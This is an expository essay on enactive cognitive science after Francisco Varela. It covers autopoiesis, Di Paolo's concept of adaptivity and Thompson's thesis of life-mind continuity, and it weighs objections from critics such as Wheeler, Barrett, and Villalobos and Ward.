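# Enactive cognitive science after Francisco Varela: Evan Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and sense-making

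## What Varela left in 2001: self-production and the origin of meaning

The enactive approach, or enaction, is a position in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. It holds that an organism brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity rather than finding one ready-made. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists deny that cognition consists mainly in representing the world and computing over those representations. The version that goes back to the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela adds the biological claim that minds grow out of the way living things produce and maintain themselves.

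Varela died in 2001 without finishing his account of how self-production gives rise to meaning. Evan Thompson, a philosopher and Varela's co-author, defended it at book length in *Mind in Life* (2007). He argued for life-mind continuity, the thesis that mind is an enriched form of the organisation found in all life. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2005 that meaning requires adaptivity as well as self-production. Adaptivity is an organism's capacity to detect whether it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and to act accordingly. In 2007, the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo extended the theory from single organisms to encounters between people.

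Varela came to the study of the mind through research on cells and vision. Born in 1946, he earned a doctorate in biology at Harvard in 1970 with a thesis on the insect retina, then returned to Santiago, where he and the biologist Humberto Maturana developed a theory of what makes a thing alive. He left Chile in 1973, after the coup against President Allende, whom he had supported. From 1986 he worked in Paris, first on the neurophysiology of vision and later on consciousness, and he died there at 54.

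### *The Embodied Mind* and the computer model

Varela and Thompson began writing *The Embodied Mind* in Paris in 1986. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch joined them in 1989, and the book appeared in 1991. It opposed the then-dominant view in cognitive science that the senses turn physical signals into symbols, which the brain processes step by step, as a computer does. In *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction* (2017), Thompson recalls that this model treated lived experience as irrelevant to how the mind works. Varela also thought it failed at its own task of explaining cognition. In a letter of about 1998, which Observer Web's *Francisco J. Varela* reproduces, he complained that it could not account for walking, seeing objects in a natural setting or imagination.

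The three proposed treating cognition as embodied action instead. An animal's perception depends on what its body can do, and its actions change what it perceives. Colour was one of their main examples, and Thompson later defended a relational account of it, in which colours depend on the perceiver as well as on surfaces. The book also drew on Buddhist accounts of meditation, because they wanted cognitive science and a disciplined study of experience to inform each other.

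It is debatable how much of the computer model this overturns. In a 2017 exchange with Thompson, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini pointed out that one system can be a computer, respond to stimuli, run sequentially at a high level and in parallel at a lower one, and organise itself at the same time. Thompson replied that stimuli modulate brain activity that is already under way and do not drive it. For instance, ongoing neural rhythms affect whether a person perceives two stimuli a fixed interval apart as simultaneous or successive. He did not contest Piccinini's remark that mainstream neuroscience relies on computational ideas more today than it did in the heyday of symbolic AI. After this exchange, the book's case is good against the picture of the brain as a machine that waits for input, but weaker against computational theories of the brain in general. To offer a real alternative, the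 enactive approach has to draw on Varela's earlier work in biology.

### Self-production

Maturana and Varela sought to define life by the relations that must hold among a thing's parts, whatever the parts are made of. Scientific definitions of life usually list ingredients instead, or traits such as metabolism, growth and self-replication, as Randall Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself*. Varela, Maturana and Uribe first published their answer in English in *Autopoiesis* (1974), together with a computer simulation of a minimal case.

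Autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, is an arrangement in which a network of processes makes the components that sustain it. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) require that the components, through their interactions, continually regenerate the processes that produced them. The components must also make the system a distinct unit in space, with a boundary of its own making.

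A living cell meets both conditions. Its DNA helps specify proteins. Many of these are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make more proteins, nucleic acids and fats. Some of the products go into the membrane, which keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. The catalysts drift apart if the membrane is punctured, and nothing repairs the membrane if the reactions stop.

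A car also runs on coordinated processes, but those processes do not make its parts, which come from a factory. A crystal is ordered, but its order is static and concerns how its components are arranged, not how they are produced. Chemical reactions that catalyse one another in a flask come closer, but they do not qualify because they did not make the flask that holds them together. In the cell, the molecules come and go while the pattern of production stays constant. Maturana and Varela call this pattern the cell's organisation and insist that it is either present or absent, so on their view no system is partly autopoietic.

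A cell's surroundings constantly disturb it. On this theory, a disturbance triggers a change, but the cell's own make-up at that moment determines which change it is, so the disturbance is not an input that carries instructions. If the cell cannot compensate, it falls apart. Structural coupling is a history of such encounters in which a system and its surroundings repeatedly trigger changes in each other and so come to fit, as a foot and a shoe do after months of wear.

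Autopoiesis in the strict sense describes cells, and Varela wanted a broader concept. In 1979 he extended the idea to nervous systems and immune networks, which maintain themselves as organised wholes without building a membrane. This broader concept is autonomy. A system is autonomous when it is operationally closed, meaning that its processes depend on one another and together sustain its identity, and when it does this under precarious conditions.

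Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, describe how to find operational closure. An observer interferes with one process at a time and notes the effect on the others. Some interventions only alter another process, as when a new thermostat setting changes the temperature at which a room settles. Others stop it, as when unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation. Wherever stopping process A also stops process B, the observer draws an arrow from A to B. A set of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow coming in from another member of the set and an arrow going out to another member. The cell's membrane and metabolism form such a loop. A closed system can still depend on something outside the loop, as a plant depends on the sun, which does not depend on the plant. The observer chooses which processes to examine, but whether they form a loop depends on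 the processes themselves.

For Di Paolo and Thompson, closure alone does not make a system autonomous. In a cellular automaton, a computer grid whose squares change state according to the states of their neighbours, the squares can hold one another in equilibrium and so form a closed loop, but they would not run down without it. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness, which means that the component processes would run down if the organised whole did not sustain them. An autonomous system must constantly counteract its own decay, so it needs a steady supply of matter and energy. They add that ordinary computation can model this only in part, because a programmer can make a variable decay, but the fragility of a living process is not a function that a program could perform. Varela's formal definition of 1979 required only closure. The threat of dissolution became central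 to his thinking later, when he also changed his mind about purpose.

### From purposeless machines to natural purposes

Maturana and Varela deliberately left goals out of their definition of autopoiesis. They argued that purpose belongs to an observer's description of an organism and not to the organism itself, whereas many biologists thought apparent purposefulness, or "teleonomy", essential to living things. "Living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems", they wrote, using "machine" to mean any system that works by virtue of how its parts relate, whether or not someone built it. In their account, an observer sets a machine in a wider context, considers its earlier and later states together, and speaks as if the later state explained the earlier one. The machine itself has only components, their relations and their changes. In his preface to their book, the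 cybernetician Stafford Beer celebrated the destruction of teleology and expected it to prove as important as David Hume's attack on causality.

Varela held to this position into the 1990s. In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) describes how Varela gave it up. In June 1999 Thompson pointed out to him by email that it was hard to reconcile with his commitment to phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of purpose. He preferred to speak of sense-making, an organism's activity of treating what it meets as good, bad or neutral for its own continued existence or way of living. Thompson thought the new term still implied purpose, since an organism that makes sense of things in this way is already directed towards an end. By December Varela agreed that one recovers a "full fledged teleology", though one intrinsic to life in action.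 Thompson suspects that illness played some part in this change, since Varela had been through a liver transplant and chemotherapy and had felt in his own body the struggle to go on living.

Varela never explained the reversal in print, and Thompson has tried to reconcile the two positions. He argues that the early theory was right to exclude purpose from the autopoietic organisation, and that purpose arises in the relation between a concrete organism and its environment. This only partly reconciles them, because Maturana and Varela had also assigned any link between outside events and the organism's changes to the observer's domain of description. Defenders of the later view still have to show that the link has significance for the organism, and not just for the biologist observing it.

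### The argument of 2002

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), published the year after Varela's death, sets out to show exactly that. Andreas Weber and Varela begin with Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* of 1790. Kant saw that an artefact serves an end outside itself, whereas each part of an organism exists through the others and for their sake. He called such a thing a natural purpose, both cause and effect of itself. He thought that no Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanism alone, and that human beings cannot understand organisms without the idea of purpose but cannot know whether the purpose is really there.

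Weber and Varela believe that two later developments together remove the obstacle. The first is the theory of autopoiesis, which describes in material terms the circle of part and whole that Kant could only postulate. The second is the philosophy of life that Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, built on the fact of metabolism from the 1950s onward. A stone lasts by remaining the same matter, whereas an organism must keep exchanging its matter to stay alive. Its form is free of any particular matter but always needs a fresh supply, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". This need gives rise to concern, because a being that exists only through its own activity can fail to keep existing. Jonas thought this was how value entered the universe, since things can matter only to a being that can die.

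Jonas also held that "life can only be known by life". People recognise striving in a bacterium that swims away from a poison because they know striving in themselves. A sceptic will call this projection. Weber and Varela can answer that biochemists can study the circular organisation whatever anyone feels about it. That settles any doubt that the organisation exists, but not the doubt that the bacterium has any concern. They concede that most biochemists describe the loop of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, but maintain that the same loop also establishes a point of view.

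Their case for this has three steps. The first is that self-production sets a norm. A cell exists as long as its processes keep making one another, so some changes preserve it and others destroy it. No designer or observer has to supply that standard. They write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation".

Next, the organism evaluates its encounters by that norm. Outside events matter to it only as they affect its continued self-production, and they attract or repel it accordingly. Varela's favourite example was a bacterium in a sugar solution. The cell tumbles until it happens on a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, then swims forward. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar and rotating flagella propel it, so its sensing and its movement depend on each other. Sucrose has its molecular structure whether or not there are bacteria, but it is food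 only in relation to a metabolism that can use it.

Weber and Varela conclude from this that self-production brings with it a point of view on the world. They distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts on it, from its world, the environment as it matters to that organism. Most of what happens around a bacterium never enters its world, and what does enter has a "surplus of signification" beyond anything a chemist could measure. On this account, meaning began with the first cells, before brains existed. Weber and Varela even speak of subjectivity in the simplest organisms. Thompson is more careful and holds that a cell can make sense of its surroundings without being conscious, since there is no reason to think it has any access to its own sense-making.

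The argument is weak where it moves from having a norm to evaluating by it, a step for which Weber and Varela give no separate argument. An individual that produces itself is, they write, "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". Yet a standard can hold for a thing that never applies it. Heat, for example, can destroy a cell whether or not anything in the cell registers the rising temperature. The bacterium is a persuasive example because it responds to a difference between better and worse, and changes course before it comes to harm. Neither of the two conditions for autopoiesis requires that ability. A system either satisfies them or does not, and it could satisfy them through sturdiness alone until it broke down. This leaves open whether a system that produces itself thereby evaluates what it meets, or whether evaluation takes something more.

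## Di Paolo's correction: why staying alive is not yet sense-making

Di Paolo argued in 2005 that evaluation requires more than self-production. He accepted Weber and Varela's view that self-production gives an organism a norm of its own, and he kept their idea of sense-making. But he thought the norm was too coarse to support sense-making. A system is either autopoietic or not, so by this standard every change a cell survives counts the same.

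A bacterium that swims towards more sugar may be able to live in both a weak solution and a strong one. If so, it produces itself equally in both. Sugar is food for it in both, so the relation between sucrose and metabolism cannot explain why the strong solution would be better. Yet Weber and Varela's description of the swim depends on the strong solution being better for the cell, and their norm does not allow for the degrees that this comparison requires.

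A biologist can supply the degrees by noting that the strong solution leaves the cell a larger reserve. But the biologist makes that comparison, and the theory needs a standard that the organism itself applies. Di Paolo looked for one in how an organism regulates itself.

### Robustness and adaptivity

Di Paolo began with viability, the range of states within which a system can go on existing. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had pictured an organism's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable its survival depends on, such as temperature or water content. The organism lives as long as the point stays inside a bounded region.

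Within that region, a self-producing system can usually absorb a range of disturbances and internal changes without falling apart. This tolerance is called robustness. Maturana and Varela's theory requires only that the organisation survive, although they spoke of a cell "compensating" for disturbances, which suggests active correction.

Adaptivity requires more than survival. Di Paolo's definition sets two conditions, which apply when the system's state is close enough to the limit. First, the system must distinguish tendencies that lead towards the limit from those that lead away, and act accordingly. Second, this action must turn the dangerous tendency into a safe one, or at least bring it closer to one, so that the system does not cross the limit. The system has to do this only in some circumstances, so an adaptive organism can still die of something it cannot detect, as people can die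 of radiation.

The definition grades tendencies as well as states, so it involves time. A network's current organisation determines whether it produces itself, but not whether it is in danger, which depends on how the network is changing.

### A cell, a better cell and a robot

Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10, and the store is at 30 and falling by 2 a minute. The cell has ten minutes left.

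A merely robust cell lives through those ten minutes on its reserve. Its chemistry runs the same way with a store of 28 as with a store of 12, and it then dies unless sugar happens to drift past. With a store of 50 it would last twenty minutes, but it would be no more sensitive to its own decline.

An adaptive cell begins in the same way. After six minutes, with the store at 18 units, the fall triggers a search for sugar. The cell swims for three minutes, reaches a richer patch with 12 units left, and starts to gain 1 unit a minute. When the store passes 18 again, no search begins because the store is now rising. If there were no sugar within reach, the cell might instead suspend part of its chemistry and cut the loss to half a unit a minute. The 8 units above the limit would then last sixteen minutes instead of four, so the store would still fall toward the limit, but more slowly.

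A robot could be programmed to seek a charger when its battery falls to 18 and to shut down below 10. Its energy curve could match the adaptive cell's minute for minute. Di Paolo would still deny that the robot makes sense of its situation, because its norm comes from its designers. They could replace 10 with 5, or make the robot avoid chargers, and it would be the same machine. Even if physics, rather than the designers, fixes the charge at which the motors stop, a robot with a flat battery stays intact until someone plugs it in. When the cell's store drops below 10, the processes that were making the cell stop, and nothing remains to restart.

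Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, make a similar point about artefacts in general. The same physical object can be broken for one purpose and in perfect order for another, so the difference cannot lie in the object. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, add that if a designer fully specifies what a system is and the system cannot regenerate itself, it "can only follow the laws contained in its design", however flexible or lifelike its performance. They also doubt that adding a module that scores situations as good or bad would solve the problem, since on their view meaning belongs to the whole of an organism's activity.

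This is why Di Paolo requires both self-production and adaptivity. The robust cell can die but cannot respond to the risk of dying. The robot responds to a limit, but crossing that limit matters only to the robot's users.

### What the bacterium detects

Real bacteria may not fit the example, because adaptivity concerns where the cell's own state is heading, and *Escherichia coli*, the best-studied bacterium, may detect only what is outside it. It steers by comparing the current concentration of an attractant with that of a moment ago. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, recount how the biologist Julius Adler concluded in 1969 that this mechanism works independently of metabolism. Adler found that the bacteria are not attracted to some chemicals they consume in quantity, but are attracted to others they cannot use. Some mutants could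 digest a chemical but no longer swam towards it.

If Adler was right, *E. coli* approaches sugar because sugar excites a receptor, whether or not the sugar benefits the cell. Natural selection can explain why the cell has such a receptor, but that explanation would derive the norm from the history of the cell's ancestors. Di Paolo needs a norm that arises from the cell's present organisation.

Later experiments partly support him. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant removes the attraction to that chemical only. Even in *E. coli*, researchers have seen movement towards glycerol at levels similar to those at which Adler saw none. Its movement towards oxygen also depends on the cell's ability to use it.

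Egbert and colleagues also built a computer simulation to find out how little machinery such behaviour needs. Their simulated cell contains a catalyst that makes more of itself from food and energy, and the more catalyst there is, the more often the cell tumbles on the spot. A well-fed cell therefore stays where it is and a badly fed one travels, although neither has a food sensor. The simulation shows that a metabolism can steer a cell directly, but it doesn't show that any living bacterium works this way. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites evidence that *E. coli* has both kinds of mechanism, and in his own model the basic form of each failed to prolong survival in some situations. The bacterium is therefore a fair example of adaptivity for only part of what guides its swimming.

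### Action, illness and habit

Adaptivity also gave Di Paolo a way to define agency. Structural coupling runs in both directions between an organism and its surroundings, so the concept alone can't be used to tell which of them is acting. On his account, an organism is an agent when it regulates this coupling by its own norms. The adaptive cell that swims off to find sugar acts in this sense because it changes its relation to its surroundings, while the one that slows its chemistry regulates only its internal state.

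Barandiaran and Egbert illustrate the difference with a person who runs home to escape a storm and another who is pushed along by the wind. Both might take the same path, but only the runner can fail. Similarly, a bacterium can fail to climb a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

Another gap in the original theory is that it can distinguish living cells from dead ones but not healthy cells from sick ones. Adaptivity comes in degrees. An organism under stress is using much of its capacity to regulate itself, while a sick one has lost some of that capacity and can cope with fewer conditions. Suppose damage to its flagella makes the cell in the illustration take eight minutes to reach the sugar instead of three. When it sets out, it produces itself just as the healthy cell does. But if its store is then at 18, it has only 8 units to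 spare and needs 16 for the trip, so it dies on the way.

Here Di Paolo drew on the French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who defined disease by whether an individual can still establish and meet its own norms, not by how far it departs from a population's average. We therefore can't tell whether an organism is healthy or close to breaking down from how typical it is alone.

Metabolism does not set all of an organism's values. The psychologist Ivo Kohler had people wear goggles that distorted what they saw. They blundered about at first, but over days or weeks they learned to move normally again. Their lives were not in danger, since they were well fed and looked after. The goggles upset their settled way of seeing and moving, and they adapted until they had a workable one again. Di Paolo took this to mean that patterns of behaviour can generate norms too. A habit helps to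 maintain itself, because each performance makes the next more likely, and a person can find it disturbing to be unable to continue it. Such norms can even work against metabolism, as in the case of smoking.

This makes the theory more plausible for animals and people, who care about many things that have little to do with staying alive. It also makes sense-making less dependent on biological survival. If a habit can give rise to values, a machine with self-sustaining habits might have values too.

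Di Paolo was wary of drawing that conclusion from behaviour alone. A robot that darts away from a sudden shadow may look scared, but if nothing is at stake for it, it is only acting scared. More convincing behaviour would not give the robot its own reason to get away. Di Paolo left open whether artificial sense-making would need literal metabolism. The 2007 paper also leaves this open, since it requires a system to build itself "at some level of identity" but does not specify that the level must be chemical.

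### Circles and candle flames

Some critics think enactivists should never have brought purpose back. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, compare the enactive approach with Maturana's theory, which he went on developing without appealing to purpose. For Maturana, a disturbance to any physical system, not just a cell, triggers changes but does not specify them. Pressing a button on a tape recorder, for example, starts the music but does not specify it. Self-determination in this sense therefore does not distinguish living things from machines.

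They argue that operational closure does not produce purpose either. An animal's sensing and movement form a loop that runs through the environment. The loop isn't directed at anything, because no part of it is more its target than any other. Observers describe the animal as directed towards its environment because of the position they happen to observe from.

Enactivists also point out that a bacterium's make-up determines which features of its surroundings affect it. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame needs oxygen and is unaffected by argon, yet nobody thinks the flame values oxygen. If closure and selectivity produce purpose only in combination, enactivists need to explain why.

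This is a good argument against deriving a point of view from closure and selectivity alone, but Di Paolo can accept most of it. Villalobos and Ward explicitly set adaptivity aside and allow that enactivists might justify their position on other grounds. Adaptivity supplies a direction that the circle lacks, because a system's state can move toward or away from its limit wherever in the loop an observer starts. Adaptivity also distinguishes the bacterium from the flame. The flame draws in fresh air as hot gas rises, but it draws in less as it weakens, which adds to the weakening instead of correcting it.

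Their demand for an explanation still applies, since Di Paolo admits that neither self-production nor adaptivity is enough without the other. He can answer that self-production gives the system a limit of its own, and adaptivity makes the system's distance from that limit affect what it does. That explains how a norm could influence behaviour, but it does not refute someone who accepts the whole causal account and, with Maturana, regards "purpose" as a description added by an observer.

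In a later paper Villalobos and Ward made a related charge, that enactivists follow Jonas in reading human experience into all living things. One commentary, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, replies that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. Another, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the charge may also apply to the critics. The first reply fits Di Paolo's work, because his account of adaptivity describes mechanisms that biologists can test, as the work on bacterial swimming shows.

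### Value inside the safe region

Barrett welcomes the turn towards value but raises a more damaging objection for Di Paolo, arguing in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that enactive norms are purely negative. If an organism's basic value is its own persistence, then states that threaten persistence are bad, but all safely viable states are equal in value.

This brings back the problem of the two sugar solutions. Di Paolo can explain why the weak one is worse if the cell's store is slowly running down in it. But if the store is steady in both and far from the limit, his definition gives no reason to prefer the strong solution, because it applies only close to the limit. Barrett further concludes that, by Di Paolo's definition, nothing an organism does in this neutral region would count as behaviour.

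Barrett sees the same difficulty in growth and learning. An adaptive system aims only to restore itself, so it becomes richer than before only by luck. He calls this "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change" and doubts that it can account for creativity or enjoyment. Enactivists cannot simply add positive goals, because a goal that did not arise from the organism's own activity would conflict with its autonomy.

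One reply is that an organism contains several self-sustaining identities. A person's habits then impose norms even when metabolism is not at risk, which would explain why the wearers of Kohler's goggles had something to correct. Barrett grants that this enriches the theory, but the norms of each identity still concern only its own continuation. A habit can therefore explain why losing it causes unease, but not why taking up something new is appealing.

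Barandiaran and Egbert address the problem of degrees by simulating a minimal metabolism. They find a region where it is viable and a precarious region where it is still running but will probably die unless conditions change. For each precarious state, they calculate how much the environment would have to change to return the system to the viable region. These values form what they call a normative field, and the system follows a norm to the extent that its behaviour pushes conditions in the direction the field indicates.

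This makes failure gradual and reversible, which improves on a simple boundary between life and death. A system deep in the precarious region is measurably worse off than one at its edge. But a system that is already safe needs no change to bring it back, so the field does not rank one safe state above another. The model defines norm-following more precisely than Di Paolo did, but because it adds the swimming mechanism to the metabolism as a separate component, it does not show how a single process could both set the norm and follow it.

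## Thompson's "Mind in Life" and the 4E movement

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson made adaptivity part of the definition of life. Maturana and Varela had thought self-production was enough, but researchers have since described self-producing systems that do not seem to be alive. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) mentions tiny bubbles whose membrane catalyses the production of more membrane. They meet both conditions for autopoiesis, but they have no metabolism and do nothing to improve their situation. If life also requires adaptivity, such bubbles are at most forerunners of cells, and every true organism has the adaptivity that Di Paolo thought necessary for sense-making. Thompson based his case for life-mind continuity on this connection.

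### What the thesis claims

In *Précis of Mind in Life*, Thompson (2011) argues that life and mind share a set of organisational principles, and that those distinctive of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. He draws on biology to argue that any organism is autonomous, has its own norms and is in a broad sense cognitive. He then uses phenomenology to argue that features of human consciousness, such as awareness of one's body and of time, depend on the self-organising activity of a living body in its surroundings.

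Thompson's biological argument in *Reply to Commentaries* (2011) starts from the definition of life as autopoiesis plus adaptivity. Autopoiesis is one form of autonomy, and any autonomous system that is also adaptive makes sense of its surroundings. Sense-making is cognition in a broad sense, so every living thing is cognitive, or "wherever there is life there is mind".

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends largely on its definitions. Someone who defines cognition more narrowly can reject the conclusion without disputing any fact about cells. The thesis is therefore interesting only if sense-making in simple organisms resembles what people ordinarily call mind closely enough to help explain it.

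Thompson is less sure of the converse, that wherever there is mind there is life. He counts nervous systems and insect colonies as autonomous but not autopoietic, though both consist of living cells. To have a mind, a system with no living parts would have to maintain itself, regulate its own interactions with its surroundings and generate its own norms. He finds it hard to see how anything could do this without something like a metabolism, but he does not rule it out.

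The argument from experience draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described how a football pitch looks to a player. The player sees openings between opponents and lines that invite or forbid a move, rather than a neutral object, and each move he makes changes what he sees. Thompson also uses Edmund Husserl's analysis of perception. A person looking at a cup sees only one side, but she sees the cup as a solid thing with other sides that would come into view if she moved. Perceiving a solid object thus involves a tacit sense of how one could move.

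These descriptions are good evidence that human perception is active and bodily, but they are little help with bacteria. A pitch and a sugar gradient may both matter to an agent because of what it can do, though for the bacterium this claim depends on the biological argument. Thompson adds Jonas's view that ideas such as need, freedom and selfhood apply to all life, which is open to the charge of projection that critics have made against Jonas.

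### The living body and the lived body

Philosophers speak of an "explanatory gap" between matter and consciousness because a complete physical description of a brain does not seem to explain why its owner feels anything. Thompson thinks the usual statement of the problem makes it insoluble by defining the mental and the physical so that they have nothing in common. He starts instead from the body, which is both a living thing that a biologist can study and what phenomenologists call the lived body, the one a person feels and acts with. His "body-body problem" is to explain how a living body becomes a lived one. He thinks this makes the gap less than absolute, since both descriptions are of something alive, but he does not claim to have closed it.

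An obvious objection is the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without any experience. If such a creature is conceivable, no account of what living bodies do can explain consciousness. Thompson replies that the creature is harder to imagine than it seems. If Husserl is right, seeing objects in space requires an experience of one's own movement, so a creature with no bodily experience could not see as people do.

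A sceptic can reply that vision needs signals from the muscles and joints, but that nobody has to feel them. The philosopher Charles Siewert, who is sympathetic to Thompson, made a similar point and asked for proof that perception cannot be divided into a felt part and a moving part with only a causal link between them. Thompson agreed that he had not supplied it. He also accepted that his argument does not show that a physical duplicate without experience is inconceivable, though he doubts that anyone has described one coherently. His reformulation gives biologists and phenomenologists a common subject, but it does not yet explain why a self-regulating body should feel anything.

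### Does all life feel?

Thompson's thesis does not imply that all life is conscious. In 2007 he tentatively limited feeling to animals with nervous systems, but by 2022 he no longer found his reasons compelling. One reason was that a creature conscious of something must be able to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognising the feeling as one's own. Another was that self-awareness seems to need a nervous system, but this leaves open whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement.

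Thompson also thinks the opposite view, that every organism feels, is unproven. Its defenders could argue that sense-making involves attraction and repulsion, and that these involve feeling, but he finds the second claim unsupported. Biologists can explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar by its sensitivity to what helps or harms it, without adding that sugar feels good. Immune systems and insect colonies also count as autonomous on his theory, but few people regard them as individuals that feel.

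Thompson doubts that evidence alone can settle which organisms feel. Researchers would need a tested theory of consciousness to find out, but they cannot test one without already assuming something about which organisms feel. Thompson says he easily sees feeling in films of bacteria, while the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith sees none in what bacteria do, but neither impression is a strong argument. The "mind" that Thompson attributes to all life is therefore sense-making, with or without experience.

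### Wheeler's objection

Some of Thompson's critics think even this is too much. The philosopher Michael Wheeler also believes that life and mind are deeply continuous, but in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011) he argues that Thompson rules out the most plausible form of this continuity. On the natural reading, living things have certain non-mental properties, and in some organisms evolution enriches these until minds appear. Thompson can't accept this because he holds that all living things are already cognitive, so for him enrichment can only turn simple minds into complex ones.

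Wheeler considers two readings of the book. On the first, autonomy does not require autopoiesis, so a system could be cognitive without being alive, and life would be cognition with autopoiesis added. That makes life an enriched form of mind, the reverse of what readers expect. On the second, autonomy does require autopoiesis, so life and cognition coincide and neither can develop out of the other. In both cases, Wheeler suspects "something akin to panpsychism", the view that mind is present throughout nature, which hides the problem of how minds began instead of solving it.

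Wheeler's alternative relies on information and representation. The Mississippi alligator lays its eggs in nests of rotting vegetation, and the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the young, so nobody could predict an alligator's sex from its DNA alone. Wheeler argues that genes may still code for traits, much as a program carries instructions that work only on a computer with a suitable operating system. He calls the code representational partly because the pairing of DNA triplets with amino acids is arbitrary, and partly because the cell has separate machinery for reading it.

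He sees the same structure in intelligent action. Someone driving to San Jose might follow a memorised route or choose the right road and follow the signs. In the second case the driver's brain provides only part of the guidance, but its states may still code for actions against the background the road provides. Genes and brains would then share the basic principle of coded instructions that depend on a supportive environment. Since genes have no minds, this continuity runs from mindless life to mind.

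Wheeler offers this as a sketch, and it has two weaknesses. He concedes that genes may code only for proteins and not for whole traits, which would undermine the comparison with behaviour. Computers also use arbitrary codes and have separate parts for reading them, so the shared structure may not show a special connection between mind and life. But his criticism of Thompson does not depend on the sketch, so it still needs an answer.

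Thompson partly accepts it. He is willing to equate life with mind, with the caveat that he doubts whether autonomy requires autopoiesis. But he would now say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. He would keep the word "cognition" for organisms that can direct themselves at objects, as in perception, memory or thought. He denies that this leads to panpsychism, because a wave or a soap bubble does not regulate its relation to its surroundings by any norm.

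He also explains that the enrichment of life into mind comes from within life, as more complex kinds of sense-making evolve and change the simpler ones on which they depend. Human culture, for example, affects nearly every aspect of human metabolism, so people do not have a purely animal metabolism with a mind on top.

The new wording removes much of the disagreement because Thompson can now say, as Wheeler wanted, that cognition developed from something simpler. But that simpler thing already involves significance for the organism, and Wheeler wants to begin without any. Thompson does not discuss the proposal about genes and representation in his reply. The remaining question is whether adaptivity can explain significance, as Di Paolo proposed, or whether calling a bacterium's activity "sense-making" assumes what the theory should explain.

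### What it means to enact a world

Enactivists also say that organisms bring forth a world, which can sound as if organisms invent their surroundings. This wording worried Thompson when he and Varela were writing *The Embodied Mind*. Varela would write that the organism enacts its world, and Thompson would change the sentence to say that the organism and its environment enact it together. In 2011 Thompson admitted that this had not settled how equal their roles are. He argued that each affects the other, but the organism typically regulates the relation in a way that the environment does not, as when a bird glides on the wind.

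Thompson (2025) sets out his present view in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, a response to the philosopher Alva Noë, who explains perception by a practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. Noë long maintained that people make their experience and not the world, though he now thinks the difference is small. Thompson argues that Noë's own theory supports the stronger claim that people make the world too. The stimulation the eyes receive stays the same as they move along a straight line but changes as they move along a curve, so what counts as straight for a perceiver depends on how the perceiver moves. Thompson cites work by Mark Wexler showing that people judge depth and shape differently when they move themselves than when something else moves them in the same way.

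Following Di Paolo, Thompson uses "world" in two senses, neither of which refers to the universe that physicists study. In the ontological sense, a world is the meaningful setting in which things can be present, absent or possible for someone, and it cannot exist without the activity of living beings. In the ontic sense, a world is the actual surroundings that organisms alter, a process biologists call niche construction. Animals build nests and dams, and plants create shade and change the flow of nutrients. These surroundings in turn shape the organisms' bodies and habits.

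The ontic claim is easy to accept, but it gives little support to the ontological one. A beaver's dam holds back water whether or not anyone perceives it. Wexler's results show that self-produced movement affects what people perceive, but not that the shapes of things depend on perceivers. Thompson's claim is most defensible when he presents it, as he often does, as a claim about what counts as an object *for* a perceiver. That version is compatible with the ordinary belief that rivers and stones existed before life did.

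### Four Es and a notebook

Enactivism is one of four views known as 4E cognition: embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. Supporters of all four think it is a mistake to study the brain in isolation, but they disagree about what else belongs to the mind. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the rest of the body as well as the brain. According to the embedded view, people rely on their surroundings to make thinking easier, but the thinking itself stays inside them. Supporters of extended cognition count some of those surroundings as parts of the mind. Enactivists start from how an organism brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity.

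The best-known test case comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. If a process in the head would count as cognitive, they say, a process outside it that does the same job should count too. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook. An embedded theorist would say that the notebook is a useful aid but isn't part of Otto's mind.

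Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, reject the comparison this argument rests on. Clark and Chalmers take what happens in the head as the model of a cognitive process and ask whether the notebook matches it. Thompson and Stapleton argue that cognition is a relation between an organism and its environment, so it makes no sense to ask where it is located. Brain processes, in their view, take part in this relation but are not cognitive by themselves.

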